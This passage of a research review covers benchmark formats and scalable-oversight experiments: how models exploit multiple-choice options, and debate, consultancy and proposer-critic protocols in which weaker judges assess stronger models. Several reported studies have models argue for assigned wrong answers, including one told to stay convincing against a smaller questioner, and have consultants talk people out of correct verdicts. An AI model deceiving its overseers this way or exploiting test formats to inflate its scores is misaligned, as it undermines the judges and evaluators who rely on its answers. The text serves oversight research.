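Free response also lets a model decline to answer. In the news study, the graders failed replies such as "I could not find...", while the multiple-choice format required a letter. A chatbot that admits it found nothing therefore loses the points it would have won by guessing, although most users would prefer the admission.

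### How models use the options

Options can help a model besides letting it guess. It may recognise an answer that it could not have produced, or reject options that are clearly wrong. It can also work backwards: if it can't derive the speed in the special relativity question discussed earlier, it can put each listed speed into the formula for kinetic energy and see which one gives half the rest energy.

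Answer options can even let a model get credit for a wrong calculation. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models answered the same problems both by choosing from options and by writing code to compute the answer. When the code gave a badly wrong value, the model often reached the same value in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it noted that its value was not among the options. Some problems also asked for several quantities, and a correct letter earned full credit even when the code got one of them wrong. Strict grading can't explain the gap between the formats, because the study accepted computed answers within 20% of the key when measuring it.

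Answer options can also reveal a mistake when the model's answer is not among them. Chandak and colleagues reproduce Gemma 3 27B's free response to the MMLU-Pro entropy question discussed earlier. The correct answer is 0, but the model answered 2.89 J/K, which is the entropy change for the gas alone. None of the ten options is 2.89 J/K, so a model that sees them has a reason to check its work.

Each of these explanations calls for a different comparison:

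| Possible cause of the drop | Comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Guessing | Actual multiple-choice score and the score that guessing predicts |
| Recognising the answer | Free response and a choice made immediately after the model has finished reasoning |
| Working backwards | Reasoning before the options appear and reasoning afterwards |
| Rejecting options one by one | Ordinary options and a list that sometimes lacks the correct answer |
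| Ambiguous stems | Drop on questions that pass an ambiguity filter and drop on those that fail it |
| Grader error | The grader's verdicts and a specialist's |

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* ran several of these comparisons with 27 models and 15 question sets. In one format, the model reasoned about the question before seeing the options, then had to reply with a single letter. Scores in this format still predicted free-response performance well. When large models could reason after seeing the options, they did significantly better than in free response, even after adjusting for the benefit of picking the option closest to their own answer. This suggests that recognition matters less than how a model uses the options while it reasons. The single-letter format doesn't work for reasoning models, which can't be made to choose immediately because they always write out some reasoning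 before they answer.

The researchers also added the option "No other option is correct". With four options, it replaced the correct answer on a quarter of the questions and a distractor on the rest, so always choosing it would score no better than chance. When the correct answer is missing, someone who picks the nearest value or the least implausible option will be wrong, but someone who works backwards by checking each value against the question can still find that none fits. The change reduced the models' gain from reasoning over the options and narrowed the gap between reasoning models and others. Harder distractors did not reliably have this effect, and they increased the gain for some models.

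### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen measured how often all the models in a pool get the same question wrong, because choosing among their answers cannot help when none is right. With options, this happened on none of 130 GPQA Diamond questions, which puts the true rate below about 3%. Without options, all 18 models answered 10 of 79 questions incorrectly (12.7%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 22%).

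Guessing could produce this contrast even if the models were equally ignorant in both formats. Suppose that none of the 18 models can solve a four-option question and each picks an option at random. The chance that all of them miss is:

(3/4)¹⁸ ≈ 0.006

With ten such questions, the expected number that every model gets wrong is only 0.06. On average, four or five of the 18 models would guess each answer correctly, so the question would look hard but solvable. Unsolvable questions are even harder to detect with more models. Chen's multiple-choice figure comes from 52 models, and the chance that all of them would guess wrong on such a question is about one in three million.

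Real models don't guess independently. If most of them tend to choose the same distractor, they can all get a question wrong together, and more options also make this more likely. In the same study, all 15 models in a pool failed on six of 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. A researcher looking for unsolvable questions in multiple-choice results should therefore check which questions models answer correctly no more often than guessing predicts, rather than look for questions that every model gets wrong.

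Chen concludes that the answer format, not the subject, determines whether models fail together. The calculation supports this for multiple choice, but the ten failures without options may not all come from hard questions. Removing the options can make it impossible to give the answer the key requires, as with the GPQA question about telling two quantum states apart.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* shows that a faulty key can have the same effect. During development, many models repeatedly gave the same answer to some short-answer questions, and that answer turned out to be a valid synonym missing from the key. The benchmark also keeps every question that no model answers correctly and flags it for a human expert. Chen's ten questions warrant the same review.

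Some joint failures are real. Chen also gave 18 models 63 competitive programming problems and ran the programs they wrote against tests. All 18 models failed on five of the problems (7.9%). Every problem had a known solution that passed the same tests, so none was impossible or had a faulty key.

### Filtered questions and stripped ones

Chandak and colleagues' filter rejected 72 of the 198 Diamond questions. At that rate, about 29 of Chen's 79 questions would be unsuitable, enough to include all ten that every model got wrong.

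The reported drop was larger on Chandak and colleagues' filtered questions (more than 20%) than on Chen's unfiltered ones (15 points), the opposite of what we would expect if ambiguity were the main cause. A large drop therefore doesn't require ambiguous stems. But the difference between the two figures is not a valid estimate of the effect of ambiguity, because the studies used different models and graders. Weaker models also gain more from guessing, so they lose more when the options are removed. A model that scores 40% without options would gain 15 points from guessing among four, while one that scores 77% would gain only six.

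A better test would use the same models on both groups of questions. Suppose accuracy falls by 15 points on the 126 questions that pass the filter and by 30 points on the 72 that don't. Ambiguity could then explain up to 15 points of the drop on the rejected questions, or about five points across all 198. This estimate would be rough because the groups also differ in subject and in how much calculation they require. Chandak and colleagues have published their filtered list and Chen has released every model's results, so researchers could make a first attempt without running new models.

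Ambiguity may affect rankings too. Chandak and colleagues suggest that unsuitable questions act as noise and matter less for comparing models than for measuring their accuracy. But Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B dropped considerably in the rankings on the full MMLU-Pro when the options were removed, though not on the filtered questions. One possible reason is that some models tend to match the answer keys' level of detail, which helps them on questions that don't specify how much detail is required.

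### Judging options one at a time

Some formats keep the options but stop the model from comparing them. Chandak and colleagues tested two such formats on the hardest problems in MATH, using Qwen2.5-7B, which solved about 52% of the problems without options. They used Scott's π to measure how well success in each format agreed with success in free response, which a rule-based checker graded.

| Format | What the model does | Scott's π |
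|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | Picks from the full list | 0.26 |
| Option-by-option verification | Judges each option true or false without seeing the others | 0.43 |
| Likelihood scoring | Sees only the stem, and the researcher takes the option to which it assigns the highest probability | 0.07 |

For ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were problems that the model got right only with the options. Together with a π of 0.26, this implies that the two formats disagreed on about 34 of every 100 problems, and that the model got about 29 of those right only with the options. Guessing among four options would produce about 12 such problems.

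In option-by-option verification, the model gets credit only if it accepts the correct answer and rejects all the others. Tossing a coin for each of four options would succeed only one time in 16, so guessing helps very little. The model scored about 50%, almost the same as in free response. But a π of 0.43 means that the two formats disagreed on about 28 of every 100 problems. About half of these disagreements went each way, so they cancelled out in the total. The format therefore gave a good estimate of this model's overall accuracy but a poor indication of which problems it could solve.

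Likelihood scoring probably did so badly because the model can't work anything out before the researcher compares the options. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same method on common-sense questions, which need less reasoning.

It is unfair to compare these values with the much higher 0.97 that a small matcher reached on the same problems. The matcher graded the same responses as the checker, whereas each of the other formats required a new attempt at the problem. A model may solve a problem once and fail on the next try, so two free-response runs would also disagree to some extent. Without a figure for that, it isn't clear how much of the disagreement between formats is caused by the format.

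Verifying an answer is logically at least as hard as picking one from a list, because anyone who can always tell whether a single answer is correct can find the correct option by checking each in turn. Someone who can always pick the correct option may still be unable to judge an answer on its own, since they may depend on knowing that one option must be correct. Chandak and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on MMLU-Pro and MATH. Scores for verification and free response were close together and well below those for multiple choice, but smaller models, which usually serve as the judges in oversight experiments, were worse at verifying than at answering.

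*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes another in-between format, called answer pooling. Many questions share one long list of all their correct answers and distractors, and the model must match each question to an answer. The long list makes lucky guesses rare, and a script can still check the results. The researchers can also delete some of the correct answers and tell the model that a question may have none. They then count how often the model answers questions whose correct answers were deleted and how often it declines questions whose correct answers remain. As with borrowed distractors, though, an answer written for one question may also be correct for another.

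### The gap between a judge and a stronger model

Multiple choice makes the knowledge gap between a judge and a stronger model look smaller than it is. For example, if the stronger model can answer 90% of the questions without options and the judge can answer 30%, guessing on the rest raises the judge's score more when options are given.

| | Free response | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
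| Stronger model | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Judge | 30% | 47.5% | 65% |
| Gap | 60 points | 45 points | 30 points |

The effect can be larger than guessing alone would produce. In the news study, GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, lost about 22 points without options, while Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11. *From Small to Large* also reports that options make smaller models look closer to larger ones. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Chen's best model lost almost as much as the average model.

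The relevant gap depends on the claim. If the judge will choose between two answers, the 30-point gap shows how much room there is for debate or consultancy to help. The 60-point gap better measures how much more the stronger model knows. A study that reports only four-option scores doesn't provide either gap.

Leading models score above 95% on GPQA Diamond with options, but the best model Chen tested scored only 77% without them. The lower score may overstate how much room models have to improve, because a model can fail a question that is ambiguous without its options. Such a failure doesn't show that the model needs supervision, so researchers should count only questions that are clear without options.

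None of these comparisons tested people. GPQA's experts scored 65% to 74% with four options, but these scores aren't directly comparable with a model's 77% without options, because the experts would probably score lower in free response too. Researchers who build a new set could test this with little extra work by having each validator write an answer before seeing the options and then choose one. The written answer would stay on record even if the validator changed their mind after seeing the options.

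## Overseeing answers that models write themselves

In nearly all the debate and consultancy experiments described so far, the judge chooses between two answers and knows that one of them is right. In practice, someone supervising a model usually gets a single answer, which may be wrong. An experimenter can reproduce this by removing the options from the question. A model writes an answer, the judge says whether it is correct, and the experimenter scores the verdict using the known answer.

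When a model writes its own answer, the judge has to accept or reject it instead of choosing between options. If the options are 3 and 4 stereoisomers, a judge who rules out 4 knows that the answer is 3. If a model writes 4, the judge can reject it after finding one fault in the argument, without working out that the answer is 3. Accepting a correct answer becomes harder, because the judge can't reason that the alternative is even less plausible.

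The experimenter must also establish whether each written answer is right. Tests can check computer programs, and reference matching can check answers to expert questions, but any grading error then looks like an error by the judge. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the grader wrongly fails eight of those answers. A perfect judge accepts all 80. The grader has marked 28 answers wrong, so the judge appears to have accepted eight of 28 wrong answers, or 29%.

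In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. Judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests when they had read a debate, but only 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers blame faulty tests for this result. One task says that a range of dates includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days. Both debaters counted ten and the judge agreed, but the test requires nine. A later audit, done mostly by language models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

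### Each model makes its own mistakes

Without distractors, the wrong answers are the model's own mistakes, so the experimenter can't choose how many there are or which questions they fall on. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) show how much this varies in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a weaker model questions a stronger one about its answer and decides whether to accept it. The questions were multiple-choice, but the stronger model chose its own answer.

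| Question set | Answering model | Right first answers | Score for always saying "correct" | Score for always saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 151 of 198 | 76% | 24% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 190 of 198 | 96% | 4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 of 513 | 19% | 81% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 215 of 513 | 42% | 58% |

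A judge who reads nothing can therefore look very good or very bad, depending on the model and the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made only eight mistakes on GPQA Diamond, which is too few to measure how well a judge catches mistakes.

A judge who accepts every answer can even score higher on accuracy than one who checks them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model paired with Sonnet, accepted without revision 101 of Sonnet's 151 right answers on GPQA Diamond and seven of its 47 wrong ones. If every other outcome counts as a rejection, Haiku was right 71% of the time, five percentage points less than a judge who accepts everything. But Haiku stopped 40 of the 47 wrong answers, all of which that judge would have accepted.

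### Macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues use a measure called macro-F1, which gives verdicts on right and wrong answers equal weight. Let A be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, R the number of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and E the number of mistaken verdicts of either kind. Then:

F1 for "correct" = 2A/(2A + E)

F1 for "incorrect" = 2R/(2R + E)

Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for the two classes of answer. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, with recall, the share of answers in that class that the judge identifies, and is high only if both are high.

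Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 80 of them are right. The table compares a judge who always says "correct" with one who accepts 68 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the wrong ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 80% | 160/180 = 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Checks the answers | 80% | 136/156 = 0.87 | 24/44 = 0.55 | 0.71 |

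Both judges make 20 mistakes, so they have the same accuracy, but their macro-F1 scores differ. On Sonnet's GPQA Diamond answers, Haiku's macro-F1 is 0.68, compared with 0.43 for a judge that accepts every answer.

Macro-F1 still depends on the share of answers that are right. If the model improved until 95% of its answers were right, and the careful judge still accepted 85% of right answers and rejected 60% of wrong ones, the judge's macro-F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.59. So macro-F1 works well for comparing two protocols on the same answers, but badly for comparing studies that use different models. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, as with a and b in consultancy, avoids this dependence.

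### Proposer-critic debate

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate that suits written answers. One model, the proposer, writes an answer, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, states whether it agrees. Both then argue for two rounds without seeing each other's current turn, and a weaker model decides whether the proposer's answer is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it considers false, and both can win if the answer is correct and the critic agrees with it. The main comparison is with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer without a critic.

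The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems, with hidden tests to check the programs, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it exactly to a new one. The judge saw the full problem and answer. Kenton and colleagues had found little benefit from debate in this setting, where the debaters have no hidden text to reveal to the judge.

The next table gives accuracy, calculated from the reported error rates, and the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. The stronger models answered correctly 60% to 74% of the time.

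| Stronger model / judge | Task | Judge sees only the answer | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's own verdict | Macro-F1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78% | 81% | 88% | 89% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76% | 81% | 92% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63% | 70% | 81% | 78% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83% | 82% | 83% | 80% | +1.4 |
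| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 75% | 76% | 78% | 76% | −0.2 |

Debate helped significantly in the first three pairs but not in the other two, where the study could have missed gains of up to about three to five points. Accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points, and macro-F1 rose more because most of the improvement came on wrong answers, a smaller group that gets extra weight in macro-F1. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate, while its mistakes on right programs barely changed. Accepting wrong programs is the more important error if the verdicts serve as rewards in training.

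On the puzzles, by contrast, one-sided advice (consultancy) led the Gemini judge to reject far fewer right answers than when it saw only the answer, but also to accept more wrong ones. The proposer's explanation made both right and wrong answers look better. Letting two proposers each write and defend an answer gave no significant gain over one in the larger Qwen pair, and it lowered macro-F1 in the smaller pair.

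### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if the critic offers a "usable advantage". The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the unaided judge can, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The table is consistent with the condition on the critic's ability. In the three pairs that gained, the critic's verdict was 11 to 15 points more accurate than that of a judge who saw only the answer. It was about two points more accurate in the smaller Qwen pair and less accurate in the gpt-oss pair.

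Two transcripts show how the result of a debate can depend on whether the judge checks the critic's objection correctly. One problem asks for a tree, a kind of branching network, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. When the larger Qwen pair's judge saw only the answer, it traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with three points must have a total of at least 5, so the program should not have accepted 3 or 4. The judge confirmed this, tried an input of its own and rejected the program. In a gpt-oss debate about another problem, the critic correctly objected that the program fails when the input is 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program.

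Claude Opus reviewed a wider set of transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairs, it found checking in at least 88% of correct verdicts in both consultancy and debate. With gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and in the smaller Qwen pair it fell from 67% to 53%. No person has tested the reliability of these labels. The gpt-oss judge's accuracy did not fall in debate even though it checked much less, which suggests that visible checking is a poor guide to how well a judge decides.

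Five pairs are too few to establish the rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the comparison can't show whether both are necessary. They also found the pattern in the same pairs it is meant to explain. A test on new pairs, with a prediction made in advance, would be much stronger evidence.

A further experiment with the larger Qwen pair supports the idea that the critic's lead over the judge matters. The researchers kept the transcripts but replaced the judge with a model as strong as the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge scored higher with consultancy and about the same with debate.

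The gain from debate also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through a test itself. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the original judge's consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which is why the paper gives the range of gains as 7 to 16 points. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The researchers did not try the simpler prompt on the puzzles, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there may also be partly due to a weak baseline.

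As in the earlier studies, blind trust is a hard baseline to beat. In all three successful pairs, copying the critic's verdict and ignoring the arguments would have worked about as well as using the judge. The study shows that a weaker judge can make use of a better-informed second opinion. The judge's contribution would be to catch a dishonest critic, but the study does not test this, because its critics were neither told to mislead anyone nor rewarded for it in training.

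### Rebuttals

The researchers also ran debates that ended after the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. In the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejection to acceptance, but did not reliably improve the judge's performance.

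Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter protocol of one answer, one critique and one verdict, which used about half as many tokens as a full debate for the larger Qwen pair. The finding concerns verdicts on models that had not trained on the protocol. In training, the prospect of a rebuttal might discourage a critic from inventing faults, an effect this experiment could not detect.

### True-or-false claims

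An experimenter can also give the judge a single claim to mark as true or false, such as "2,3-dibromobutane has four stereoisomers". In a debate, one side argues that the claim is true and the other that it is false. The experimenter scores the verdict against the claim's label, so nobody has to grade a written answer. The format also suits some questions that become ambiguous without options. For example, the claim "Penicillin kills bacteria by stopping them from making proteins" is simply false. But the question about the best experiment with mice still needs its list of alternatives.

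Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used this format in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, with 121 claims about COVID-19 that earlier researchers had checked against journal articles. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. They marked each claim true or false before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which argued the sides that the experimenters assigned.

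Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of debate's ten-point advantage came from participants with mainstream views, who scored 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. Among sceptical participants, the five-point difference was not significant. GPT-4o also had reference sources to cite, so part of the benefit may have come from showing people evidence they had not seen, as in the story experiments.

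With the reported subgroups combined, judges were accurate about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those figures stayed the same, judges hearing a consultant free to choose its side would be as accurate as judges of a debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and more accurate above that. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the 37% would be lower for a model's own mistakes.

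*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), also concerns factual claims and people's prior beliefs, but its judges chose between a true statement and a false one rather than assessing claims one at a time. In one pair, they had to decide whether United States policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or supported exploratory research. This is the familiar design with two listed answers and assigned sides. The researchers wrote all 100 pairs themselves, and no subject expert checked them.

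Human judges' accuracy in this study rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging from the reported percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy is within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, when used as judges without instructions to hold a particular belief, evidently knew most of the answers already. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant.

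### Realism and control

| | Two listed answers | An answer the model writes | A true-or-false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong answers | Question writer, or a model before the experiment | The model under supervision | Whoever writes the claims |
| Share of right answers | One in each pair | Set by the model's ability | Set by the experimenter |
| What the judge can compare | Two answers | Nothing, unless a critic offers an alternative | The claim and its denial |
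| How the experimenter scores a verdict | Answer key | Tests or a grader | Label on the claim |
| Closest practical task | Choosing between two proposals | Checking a model's work | Fact-checking |

Written answers come closest to ordinary supervision, and they include mistakes that no question writer would think of. But changing the model alters the number of mistakes, their difficulty and the quality of the arguments at once. Elasky and colleagues reused the same answers in each protocol, so they could compare protocols cleanly, but comparisons between pairs were less clean because every pair had different wrong answers.

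Listed answers and single claims give the experimenter more control. The same question can appear with an honest adviser and a dishonest one, so harder questions can't explain a difference in the judge's accuracy. But the wrong answers may be unrepresentative. A distractor that a specialist wrote to tempt non-experts may look nothing like a strong model's mistake, and a claim's author may not pick the falsehood that is easiest to defend. Carro and colleagues say that the assigned statements in their own study test how judges cope with typical falsehoods, whereas an adviser who wanted to mislead the judges would look for the worst case.

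### Why assigned wrong answers are still useful

Michael and colleagues assigned wrong answers so that they could test judges against a capable advocate of a falsehood. The same reason applies when models write their own answers. Even if the answers are realistic, experiments with open consultancy or proposer-critic debate may include no adviser who knows the right answer and argues for a different one.

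Rahman and colleagues' results show that an assigned advocate can talk people out of correct verdicts. In the 140 consultancies where the participant started with the right verdict and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% of verdicts were still right at the end. Among participants with mainstream views, the figure was 40%. In debates, which also include an advocate for the wrong side, participants with the same views kept about 87% of their right verdicts.

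Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of test on GPQA Diamond, with Haiku questioning Sonnet in both. In one, Sonnet defended its own answers. In the other, they told Sonnet the correct answer and instructed it to defend a wrong option. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 sessions (6%). When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to stay convincing, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 sessions (9%). The difference was not significant.

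Haiku had accepted 15% of Sonnet's own mistakes, which is only weak evidence that honest errors are harder to catch than deliberate ones. The figure comes from seven acceptances among the 47 questions that Sonnet got wrong, and those questions were probably harder for Haiku too. The deliberate falsehoods covered all 198 questions, including many that Haiku could answer by itself. Haiku also failed to accept a third of Sonnet's right answers unchanged, so its resistance to wrong answers was partly due to general strictness.

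Researchers could separate these explanations by having the model deliberately defend wrong answers to the same 47 questions, including the wrong answers it originally gave. The judge would then see two arguments for each of those original answers, one written when the model gave the answer by mistake and one written when it defended the answer deliberately. Any difference in how often the judge accepted the answers would come from the arguments.
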